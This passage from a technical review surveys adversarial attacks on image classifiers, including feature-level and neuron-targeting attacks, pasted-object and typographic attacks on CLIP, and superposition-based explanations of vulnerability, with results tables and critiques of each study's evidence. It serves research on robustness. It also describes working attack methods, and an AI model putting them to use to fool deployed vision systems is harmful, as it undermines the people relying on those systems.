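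$$A_j \approx (y_j - y^0_j) \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}(x_m)$$

where $y^0_j$ is the activation for the black image and the $x_m$ are 30 points on the line. NAA minimises the sum of these scores. Its developers also tried giving more weight to positive scores or to large ones, but treating all scores equally worked best.

With equal treatment, NAA is almost the same attack as FIA. The black image's activations stay constant during the attack, so subtracting them doesn't affect any step. Both attacks minimise a weighted sum of activations, with weights fixed from the clean image. The main difference is that FIA averages the gradient over copies with missing pixels, while NAA averages it over copies at 30 levels of brightness. The total of NAA's scores matters as little here as it did in DI-AA, although NAA's developers emphasise that it equals the network's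 output.

The table gives success rates for perturbations made on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. The last column is for a copy of that network trained on attacked images from an ensemble of three models.

| Attack | Inception-v3 itself | Inception-v4 | ResNet-v2-152 | Defended Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 100.0% | 41.1% | 32.7% | 16.0% |
| FIA | 98.3% | 83.2% | 71.6% | 36.1% |
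| NAA | 98.1% | 85.0% | 77.1% | 50.5% |

MIM, which attacks the final output, is the strongest of the three on the source network and by far the weakest on the others. When the source network was Inception-ResNet-v2, the gap in white-box success rates was larger, with 99.2% for MIM, 93.0% for NAA and 88.7% for FIA. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off when choosing which layer to attack. Moving NAA to deeper layers made it stronger on the source network but less transferable.

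Wang, Guo and colleagues tested their importance scores by changing only the weights in their attack, which DI-AA's developers did not do. Attacks weighted by averaged gradients transferred to other networks far better than attacks that used the plain gradient or no weights. Hsieh and colleagues found that more elaborate maps hardly improved on the plain gradient, but they attacked the same network that supplied the gradient. The two results are compatible because the plain gradient describes that network in detail, while averaging removes details that other networks may not share.

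### NAT: one neuron at a time

Some attacks train a generator, a second network that turns any image into an attacked one in a single pass. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) examined two such attacks, LTP and BIA, which train the generator to push a whole layer's activations away from their values on the original image. The generators added almost the same circular pattern to every photograph. In the layer that LTP attacked, 424 of the 512 neurons (here, channels, each a filter applied across the image) hardly changed, and one changed far more than any other. Nakka and Alahi then synthesised images to activate the eight most disturbed neurons, and all eight showed similar circular textures, so LTP had mostly disturbed one concept.

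LTP's loss may partly explain this. It adds up squared changes, so moving one neuron by 10 counts for more than moving ten neurons by 3 each. Nakka and Alahi did not examine FIA and NAA, which optimise each image separately, so the finding may not extend to them.

NAT trains a separate generator for each neuron $j$, to maximise the change in that neuron alone:

$$\left\| f_l^j(x) - f_l^j(x') \right\|_2^2$$

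Nakka and Alahi briefly trained 512 generators on VGG-16, kept the 40 whose perturbations transferred best to another network, DenseNet121, and trained those fully. They then attacked 41 ImageNet networks with an L∞ budget of 10/255. The table gives the average share of images whose label changed. With ten or forty tries, an image counts as changed if any try changes its label.

| Target networks | Best earlier generator | NAT, one try | NAT, ten tries | NAT, forty tries |
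|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 transformers | 18.9% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

Only the one-try column is comparable with the earlier attacks, which had one try each. DenseNet121 was used to select the generators and was also one of the 41 targets, which could inflate NAT's results. Selecting with VGG-16 instead lowered the forty-try results by only about one to two points. But the one-try result is more sensitive to the selection because it depends on which generator ranks first.

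One generator was the best of the 40 against 23 of the 41 targets, so part of the one-try gain may come from finding a neuron that happens to transfer well. The generator for neuron 241 produced a pattern much like those of LTP and BIA, which supports the claim that those attacks had converged on one concept. Generators trained on random mixtures of neurons would be a useful comparison. If they transferred equally well, the benefit would come from narrowing the objective rather than from targeting a neuron that represents one concept.

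### Transfer rates are not robust accuracy

FIA, NAA and NAT need white-box access to a source network, but their developers judge them mainly by how well their perturbations transfer to other networks. A transfer rate depends on both the source and the target, and it can greatly understate how vulnerable the target is. NAA's perturbations from Inception-v3 failed on 22.9% of images against ResNet-v2-152, but MIM fooled the same target on 99.4% of images when it used that network's own gradients, so 22.9% is not the target's robust accuracy.

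Transfer rates can also include errors that the target would have made anyway. Zhang, Wu and colleagues ran NAA and four other attacks, all with added image transformations, against a network adversarially trained with PGD. Their success rates all fell between 41.5% and 46.8%, while the same attacks ranged from 37.0% to 83.2% against a defence based on image compression. The most likely reason for the narrow range is that the adversarially trained network already misclassified many of the clean images. Subtracting its clean error rate would show how much each attack contributed.

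Shared internal geometry is one proposed explanation for why perturbations transfer at all.

### Copy-and-paste attacks

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found attacks by looking for mistakes in a network's internal features. They passed a million photographs through InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a plane so that similar ones were close together, divided the plane into cells and averaged each cell. For each average, they generated an image that would produce similar activations. They also estimated how strongly each cell supports a class by multiplying its activations by the gradient of that class's logit.

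Sorting the cells by how much they favour one class over another shows what separates the two. When Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they noticed a detector that seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. This suggested that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would make the network label it a shark. A small baseball changed the label to "great white shark", while a larger one changed it to "baseball". A detector for steam locomotives also seemed to help the network recognise a scuba diver's air tanks.

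For each attack, Carter and colleagues tried ten sample patches on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the label to the class they had predicted about 40% of the time, or 50% if the attacker could choose the best corner and size. They compared each attack with a patch of random noise, to check that it didn't work just by covering the original object. They acknowledge that patches optimised by gradient are much more effective. They also warn that many comparisons between classes yield no such attack, and they tested only one network.

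These success rates are modest, but in this experiment a person used an explanation to predict a new error, and the prediction was often correct on images that had not been used to find it. The studies of StrAttack, GSE and ATOS did not do this.

### Typographic attacks

CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a tabby cat" and picking the closest. An attacker can exploit this by writing the name of another class on the image. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) illustrate the attack in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* by writing "tiger" on an ImageNet photograph. They credit the discovery to Goh and colleagues, who had studied CLIP's neurons. This single example shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

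The attack shows that CLIP can treat a written word as evidence that the thing it names is present. Joseph and colleagues trace this weakness to CLIP's training on images and text together. They also found internal features that respond to writing in images, and suppressing those features was a good defence. This is stronger evidence than the altered image alone because it connects the error to features inside the model. An experimenter could confirm that the word's meaning matters by writing a nonsense word of the same size in the same place.

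### Robust feature-level adversaries

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, use an image generator to search for recognisable features. They alter the internal activations of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images, until it draws a patch that fools a ResNet50 classifier. The patch covers one sixteenth of the image and has to work on many photographs and in random positions. If $\delta$ is the change inside the generator, $A$ produces the attacked image, $C$ is the classifier and $t$ is the target class, the attack minimises

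$$\mathbb{E}\left[ L\left(C(A(x,\delta)), t\right) + L_{\text{reg}}(A(x,\delta)) \right]$$

averaged over photographs, positions and small transformations. The second term discourages fine, noisy patterns. Optional terms reward a patch that looks realistic and like some definite class, but not like the target class.

Casper and colleagues compared this method with six simpler versions, making 250 patches with each. Ordinary pixel-level patches were the least effective at fooling the network. The generator's patches are also arrangements of pixels, so the pixel search either stopped at a poor solution or produced patches that generalised less well to new photographs. Restricting the search to realistic features seems to have made the attack both stronger and easier to interpret, at least at this level of optimisation.

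They also printed the best ten of 100 disguised patches and photographed each beside nine objects. The network's average confidence in the target class was 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so the patches worked well in some photographs and hardly at all in others.

A generator makes almost any patch look natural, so the network may not respond to what people see in the patch. To check for this, Casper and colleagues tested their interpretations with real objects. Patches designed to make the network classify bees as flies contained colourful circles, which suggested a traffic light. Pasting a traffic light into one photograph of a bee changed the network's prediction from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

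The examples show that such errors exist, but not how common they are. For each attack, Casper and colleagues show only the six images out of 50 on which the pasted object raised the target's confidence most, and they usually tried up to ten pictures of the object. An unbiased test would choose the picture beforehand, report results for all 50 images, and compare the object's effect with that of unrelated objects of the same size.

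*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes a later method that doesn't need a person to interpret the patches. It searches natural images for patches that cause a chosen error. The search revealed, for example, that the network tends to classify envelopes as cartons when a picture of a cat is pasted into the image. The paper illustrates each pattern like this with ten patches, which makes it easier to see what the patches have in common.

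### Attacks on a readable concept layer

In a concept bottleneck model, the attacker doesn't have to discover the features, because the model already has a list of them. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* attacks a model that scores photographs of 15 bird species on 312 concepts, then classifies them with a linear layer. If $w_y$ and $w_t$ are the concept weights for the true and target classes, and $\beta$ is the gap between their logits, the smallest L2 change that brings the two logits level is

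$$\delta = \frac{\beta}{\|w_t - w_y\|_2^2}\,(w_t - w_y)$$

On the undefended model, the average change had an L2 size of 0.46, where each concept runs from 0 to 1. A change of that size could move one concept by 0.46 or all 312 by about 0.03 each. As on any linear classifier, the smallest L2 change is usually spread over many inputs, so an attack on a readable layer may still be hard to read. Minimising the L1 size instead would usually change only one or a few concepts.

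The paper also proposes a training penalty, SPECTRA, that makes these changes larger. The abstract reports an increase from 0.46 to more than 4,200 while accuracy stays within 2.2% of the original, but no model in the results achieves both. The model with an average change of 4,250 was 61.6% accurate, compared with 72.2% for the undefended model. The model that lost two points of accuracy had an average change of 14.3.

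The larger figure cannot be an ordinary distance to the nearest wrong label. Two sets of 312 scores between 0 and 1 can be at most $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. If a correctly classified bird were farther than that from every boundary, the model would give every bird the same label. The cause may be one of the paper's two attack formulas, which makes the target lead every other class by the same tiny margin and so forces all the others to tie. With logits of 3, 2 and −5, an attacker who wants the second class only has to close a gap of 1, but this formula also makes the third class tie with the first.

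The attack also changes concept scores, not photographs. The paper includes a theorem that a larger change in concepts always needs a larger change in pixels, but this isn't true in general. For example, if "striped" rises ten times as fast as one input changes, and "yellow" rises only as fast as another does, then raising "striped" by 0.5 takes an input change of 0.05, while raising "yellow" by 0.2 takes a change of 0.2. The only evidence from real images is two albatross photographs, one with PGD noise on the tail and the other with random noise on the breast. Both changes fooled the undefended model but not the defended one.

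The concept attack shows which concepts separate two species, but anyone with the classifier's weights can read that directly from them. Its main contribution is measuring how small the margins are.

### What changes when a perturbation need not be small

Pasted objects and patches far exceed the usual perturbation budgets. On a 224-by-224 colour image, a patch covering one sixteenth of the area changes up to 9,408 values. If each value changes by 0.3, the L2 size is about 29, nearly ten times the limit of 3 that the defended ResNet50 in the GSE experiments was trained to resist. The largest single change can be close to 1.

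In return, the attacker gets a change that people can describe and that may work on many images without a new search. It can also survive printing and photographing, which changes of a few brightness levels often do not. Such attacks can expose errors that might happen by accident. For example, a traffic light could appear behind a bee in an ordinary photograph, but PGD noise would not.

But attacks without a size limit have no common scale. Two successes in five with a pasted baseball cannot be compared with 44% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a model that is robust within a small L∞ budget may still be fooled by the baseball. To compare two pasted objects fairly, researchers would need to match their area, their position and the effort spent choosing them.

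The correct label is also less certain. A small perturbation is supposed to leave the object unchanged, so any new label is an error, but a large patch can hide the object or introduce another one. When the baseball dominates the whale photograph, "baseball" is a reasonable answer, but "great white shark" is wrong however large the baseball is. Casper and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful when the network's label disagrees with a human observer's, and they don't insist that all their pictures of traffic lights with added bees are adversarial.

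### Readable perturbations from ordinary attacks

An attack may produce readable changes simply because of the network it targets. Adversarially trained networks often have "perceptually aligned" gradients, which resemble parts of real objects. Ordinary PGD follows these gradients, so its perturbations can look like features of the target class even though PGD is not designed to produce readable changes.

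Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, estimated how far attacked images were from realistic ones on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it, and used the distance between each image and its reconstruction as the estimate. Attacks on adversarially trained networks produced images closer to realistic ones than attacks on ordinary networks did, and training against stronger attacks brought the images closer still.

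Their proposed cause is a tilted decision boundary. Suppose two classes are centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the second coordinate hardly varies in real data. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_1 + 10x_2$ will do well on clean data. But the smallest L2 perturbation that takes (1, 0) to its boundary has a length of about 0.1 and is almost entirely in the second coordinate, so it looks nothing like the other class. Adversarial training would push the classifier towards using the sign of $x_1$ alone. The smallest perturbation then has a length of 1 and points directly towards the other class, so the change in the boundary makes the attack more difficult and its perturbation easier to interpret.

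Kim and colleagues found this pattern in a small two-dimensional experiment but present it as a conjecture for image networks. Their distance measure relies on an autoencoder, which may reconstruct smooth changes more easily than noisy ones, whether or not the changes are realistic. They also left out attacks that failed, so the networks may have been compared on different images.

They warn that a sharp-looking gradient can be misleading, since some attribution methods produce clear pictures by partly recovering the input image, regardless of the network's decision. To test the gradients without relying on appearance, they replaced the pixels ranked highest by the gradient with a constant, retrained a classifier on the altered images and measured how much accuracy it lost. They also tried removing the lowest-ranked pixels. Stronger adversarial training generally improved the rankings, with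 one exception among their settings, but it tended to lower accuracy on clean images.

This complicates the evidence from attacks designed to be readable. Heshmati and colleagues' counterfactuals showed meaningful features on robust networks but not on ordinary ones, as expected from perceptually aligned gradients. Showing that an attack itself makes a perturbation readable would require running ordinary PGD on the same network, with the same target and perturbation size, and asking people to name both changes without knowing which attack made them. The feature-level attacks, by contrast, used an ordinary ResNet50, and much of their readability came from BigGAN.

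### Do aligned gradients make a network robust?

Robust networks tend to have aligned gradients, but it is harder to show that networks with aligned gradients are robust, because a gradient's direction does not determine how far away the decision boundary is. In the two-dimensional example, if the class centres move to (0.05, 0) and (−0.05, 0), the untilted classifier's gradient still points from one class to the other, but a change of just over 0.05 is now enough to cause an error.

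Some evidence supports the converse. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) trains networks to keep their explanations stable under attack. The networks became robust classifiers and had readable features much like those of adversarially trained networks. Ordinary training and IG-Norm, another explanation-based method, did not produce such features. But the successful method was also designed to improve robustness, so the result does not isolate the effect of aligned gradients.

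*Towards White Box Deep Learning* (Satkiewicz, 2024) cites work by Ganz and colleagues and by Srinivas and colleagues as further evidence that aligned gradients imply some robustness, then argues that a network can be interpretable without being robust. The paper's example is a four-layer network with about 5,000 parameters that tells handwritten 3s from 5s. Its main features look like pieces of the digits. Without adversarial training, it reaches 99.5% accuracy on clean images and about 92% under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 0.3.

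Most of that robustness comes from the first layer, which roughly sorts pixels into off, undecided and on. Without this layer, robust accuracy falls to 0%, even though the network still relies on readable pieces of digits. The layer helps so much at this budget because its thresholds are 0.365 and 0.556. Brightening a black pixel by 0.3 leaves it below the lower threshold, and darkening a white pixel by 0.3 leaves it above the upper one. A change of 0.4 would push a black pixel out of the "off" range.

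The example shows that readable features are not enough for robustness, which contradicts a broad claim about interpretable networks. It is only indirect evidence against the narrower claim about gradients, because Satkiewicz did not measure whether the gradients of the network without its first layer were perceptually aligned.

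## Can an attack be predicted from a network's internal geometry?

A perturbation that looks like static is still interpretable in one sense if someone can predict its direction from the network's weights. The best-developed predictions rely on superposition, in which features overlap because the network stores more of them than it has dimensions. An attacker can use this overlap to change the network's output through features that shouldn't affect it.

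### How features interfere

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes small networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. With five features and two dimensions, the network represents only the two most important features, at right angles, if the features are active most of the time. If each feature is zero 90% of the time, the network represents all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

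If the five directions have length 1, fully activating one feature gives its two neighbours a reading of 0.31 each and the other two a reading of −0.81 each. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, and a bias of −0.31 removes the positive ones. This works well on sparse data, where two features are rarely active together, but an attacker can choose these rare combinations. Activating both neighbours of an inactive feature gives it a reading of 0.62, twice what the bias removes.

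In general, if feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, v_j^\top v_i$$

The sum, called interference, disappears if all the directions are at right angles, which is impossible with more features than dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 reads ImageNet's 1,000 classes from only 512 dimensions, so its class directions have to overlap.

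### Deriving the attack

Stevinson and colleagues study a task whose correct answer is known even after an attack. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network has two linear layers. An encoder $W_e$ compresses the input to $h = W_e x$, and the logit of class $c$ is $w_c^\top h$.

To move an input from class $j$ towards class $k$, an attacker has to raise the difference between their logits. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by

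$$(w_k - w_j)^\top W_e\, \delta = g^\top \delta, \quad \text{where } g = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g^\top \delta$ is at most $\|g\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, and it reaches this maximum only when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$. The best perturbation of L2 size $\varepsilon$ is therefore

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

If class $j$ leads by a margin of $\beta$, the smallest L2 perturbation that closes the gap has a size of $\beta / \|g\|_2$.

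In the trained networks, the encoder direction for each input nearly matches the direction of the class it supports. The attack therefore adds evidence for every class whose direction lines up with $w_k - w_j$ and removes evidence for every class whose direction points the other way, including classes that are neither the source nor the target.

### Four classes in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two dimensions and four classes, with one input for each class. Classes 1 to 4 have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so each direction is at right angles to its neighbours and opposite the remaining one. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, $w_2 - w_1$ is (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four directions give $g = (-1, 1, 1, -1)$.

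If the input is (1, 0, 0, 0), class 1 has all the evidence and leads by 1. Since $g$ has length 2, a perturbation of size 0.5 closes the gap. It changes each of the four inputs by 0.25, giving (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25), which the network compresses to (0.5, 0.5). Classes 1 and 2 now have equal logits, although class 1 still has three times as much evidence as any other class. A slightly larger perturbation makes the network give the wrong answer.

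This happens because the compressed input contains only the difference between the evidence for class 1 and the evidence for class 3, so adding evidence for class 3 has the same effect on the network as removing evidence for class 1. With four dimensions, each class can have its own direction, and the attack no longer includes the unrelated inputs.

| | Two dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
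| Direction of the attack | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 0, 0) |
| L2 size that produces a tie | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Input at the tie | (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| True lead of class 1 at the tie | 0.5 | 0 |

In four dimensions, any tie in the network is also a tie in the evidence, so an attacker can change the network's answer only by changing the correct answer.

The example ignores input limits, which would rule out a value of −0.25. If the fourth input has to stay at zero, the best attack changes each of the other three by 1/3 and has an L2 size of 0.58. After this attack, class 1 still has twice as much evidence as class 2 or class 3.

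### Does PGD find the predicted direction?

PGD's perturbations closely matched the predicted ones, though slightly less so in larger networks. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the output layer did not change the figures for the two larger networks.

For a linear network with cross-entropy loss and an input of class $j$, the gradient that PGD follows is

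$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{c \neq j} p_c \, W_e^\top (w_c - w_j)$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. This is a weighted sum of the predicted attacks towards all the other classes. When only one rival is plausible, PGD follows the predicted attack towards it almost exactly. Having more plausible rivals may be why the match is weaker with 90 classes.

Random directions are a weak baseline, since any perturbation that moves an input from $j$ to $k$ in a linear network must point at least partly along $g$. Attacks without access to the gradient are a harder test. On the largest network, the similarity was 0.79 for SPSA, which estimates the gradient from small changes in the output, and 0.55 for Square Attack.

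Varying the amount of compression is more informative. Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct answer. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, they found no adversarial example in 1,000 attempts. They also measured robust accuracy at an attack size of 0.2 for different amounts of compression.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
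|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy with one class per dimension can be below 100% even without adversarial examples, because it may also be lowered by ordinary mistakes and by perturbations that change the correct answer. Having more classes could itself make the task harder, but this doesn't explain the whole decline, because the network had 87.2% robust accuracy with ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

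### Why attacks transfer

The theory also offers a reason why a perturbation made on one network can fool another. Suppose a second network has the same arrangement of directions, but rotated or reflected by a matrix $Q$. Its encoder is $QW_e$ and its class directions are $Qw_c$. Since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix, the best attack does not change:

$$(QW_e)^\top Q(w_k - w_j) = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

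A different arrangement of the class directions can cancel the attack. If classes 3 and 4 swap directions in the two-dimensional example, the network compresses both the perturbed and the clean input to (1, 0).

Stevinson and colleagues varied the arrangement of classes by changing which inputs tended to be active together. With seven classes in two dimensions and independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. Linking the classes in pairs raised this to 33%. Linking each class to its neighbours in a ring produced nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% of attacks transferred.

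These conditions change the data as well as the geometry. Neighbours in the ring may often have similar amounts of evidence, which could make the inputs easier to attack regardless of which network produced the perturbation. A cleaner test would be to train all the networks on the same data, then compare how well attacks transfer between networks with similar arrangements and between networks with different ones.

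### What happens in image classifiers?

To test the theory on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the final classifier. Twelve nonlinear layers separate the pixels from this narrow layer, so the class directions alone no longer determine the perturbation. But the theory still predicts that an attack from class $s$ to class $t$ will change the logit of any other class $c$ in proportion to $w_c^\top (w_t - w_s)$. In one attack that changed the classification from truck to car, the perturbation also lowered the "horse" logit and raised the "ship" logit.

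They correlated these predictions with the effect of PGD's perturbation on each logit, estimated from the gradients. They left out the source and target classes, whose logits the attack changes by design. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 2/255. Overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between class directions.

| Width of the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
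|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation with the prediction | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clean accuracy | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The low clean accuracy of the narrowest transformer doesn't explain the pattern, because the correlation also fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as width increased in a ResNet-50 that was at least 94% accurate at every width. A transformer can also show the effect without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the representation's effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

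Part of the pattern may come from the number of dimensions alone. The correlation is high when PGD moves the narrow layer's output along $w_t - w_s$, and a two-dimensional output has few other directions to move in. If the class directions were evenly spaced around a circle, a random movement that favoured the target over the source would have an average correlation of about 0.6. The measured 0.89 is well above that, but computing this baseline at every width would show how much the theory explains.

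The accuracy under PGD is harder to explain if overlap in the last layer plays a large role. Widening the layer cut the overlap by four fifths, yet accuracy under PGD was almost equally low at every width, and fell from 20% to 15% of clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues use these results to argue that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened. But the results also show that separating the class directions did little to protect the network from PGD. The remaining weakness must have another source, such as overlapping features in earlier layers or patterns in the data.

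### Does the prediction give a stronger attack?

In the linear toy network, the predicted attack raises the target's logit relative to the source's at least as much as any other perturbation of the same L2 size. Making the attack interpretable therefore doesn't weaken it. The same is true under an L∞ limit if the attacker follows the signs of $g$. One exception is a targeted attack in which a third class's logit rises above the target's, because the attacker then has to raise the target's logit above that one too.

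In a real classifier, the attacker still has to find pixel changes that move the narrow layer's activations in the predicted direction. If $J$ is the table of derivatives of that layer with respect to the pixels, the best small L2 perturbation is proportional to $J^\top (w_t - w_s)$. This is the gradient of the difference between the target and source logits, which the Carlini-Wagner attack already uses whenever the source class has the highest logit other than the target's. The theory explains the structure of PGD's attacks but doesn't supply a stronger one. It can, however, predict from the last layer's weights alone which other classes an attack will favour or suppress.

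Wilkinson and Anley show on MNIST that the geometry can also help a person design a readable attack, in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*. Their network has two branches that share features. One classifies digits directly from the features, with 95.81% accuracy, and the other first compresses the features to two dimensions, with 94.34% accuracy. In those two dimensions, the features for 5 lie between those for 3 and 0, so the network should classify a combination of a 3 and a 0 as a 5.

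Wilkinson and Anley added together the pixel patterns that most strongly activate two features, producing an image resembling a 3 on top of a 0. The compressed branch confidently classified it as a 5. The other branch gave no class a strong score and ranked 3 highest, which suggests that the compression caused the classification as a 5. However, this is a new image rather than a small perturbation of an existing one, and its correct label is unclear. Compressing to two dimensions is also extreme.

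### Changing superposition and robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, changed superposition and vulnerability in turn to test whether one causes the other, since a correlation alone can't show this. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them, and an attack succeeds to the extent that it increases the reconstruction error.

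Making the features sparser increased superposition. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but dipped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. A likely reason is that each feature then interferes with only one other, and when only one of the pair is active, the ReLU removes the negative reading it produces for the other. Predicting vulnerability therefore requires knowing how the features are arranged as well as how much superposition there is.

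Changing sparsity also changes the data, so this experiment alone cannot isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis tested the reverse direction by keeping the data the same and using adversarial training. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in the networks they compared, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Removing superposition completely may be impractical, because *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that doing so in a similar experiment required training attacks as large as 80% of the input's L2 norm.

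Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real network, so they compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet18 models on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of features. Reconstruction error fell as robustness increased, which they interpreted as less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct.

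They also found that PGD increased the average number of active dictionary features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while the one-step fast gradient sign method increased it only to 128. This is consistent with PGD exploiting interference, though random noise of the same size would be a useful control.

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition, however. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features" from each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation:

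$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Four features with equal shares count as four effective features, while four with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% count as about 1.2. Adversarial training as much as doubled the effective number of features in networks that distinguished two classes and cut it by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their effective features, while late layers gained up to four times as many.

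Bereska and colleagues conclude that superposition does not simply cause vulnerability. Their results rule out the claim that a network can become robust only by storing fewer features. They don't rule out interference as a cause, because a network could store more features but arrange them so that their interference does less harm. The feature count also depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's features.

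### Brittle features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ of the input, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For labels $y$ of 1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after the worst allowed perturbation:

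$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A useful feature that fails this test is brittle, or "non-robust".

Suppose one input equals the label in 90% of examples and its opposite in the rest, while a second input always equals a tenth of the label. The second input predicts the label perfectly, so its usefulness after scaling is 1, compared with 0.8 for the first. But a perturbation of 0.2 can reverse the second input and lower its usefulness to −1, while lowering the first input's only to 0.6. A classifier trained only for accuracy would rely on the second input and be easy to fool.

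This classifier is vulnerable even though it has two features in two dimensions and no superposition, so superposition isn't necessary for vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient. Their uncompressed networks had no adversarial examples partly because every input counted equally towards the correct answer, leaving no brittle feature to exploit.

To show that brittle features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. Most of the new labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. When every image of a class received the same wrong label,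 accuracy was 43.7%, even though a network that relied on the visible objects would have learned the wrong answers. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to classify real images.

In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy, so changing the data can improve robustness without changing the training method.

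Gorton and Lewis propose another explanation for the relabelling result, in which an attack activates combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, and a new network can learn these features from the perturbations. Both accounts can also explain why attacks transfer between networks, the first because networks learn the same brittle features and the second because they arrange their features in the same way.

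Ilyas and colleagues say a feature's brittleness depends on the data and the allowed perturbations, while Stevinson and colleagues say the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class. Widening the narrow layer in the vision transformers did not make them more robust, as it should have if interference between class directions were the main cause of brittleness. This result fits Ilyas and colleagues' account better, although interference in earlier layers could also explain it.

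Brittle features are not a complete explanation either. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran made adversarial examples that do not use brittle features, and that a network cannot learn to classify normal images from them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that brittle features were of little use in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. They suggest that these features are more like shortcuts for a particular type of training than generally useful properties of the images.

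The two accounts may also describe parts of the same process. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training discards brittle features, which reduces superposition because the network has fewer features to store. In a toy network with 20 dimensions, 30 features with values of up to 6 represented robust features, and 70 with values of up to 0.2 represented brittle ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 brittle features at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

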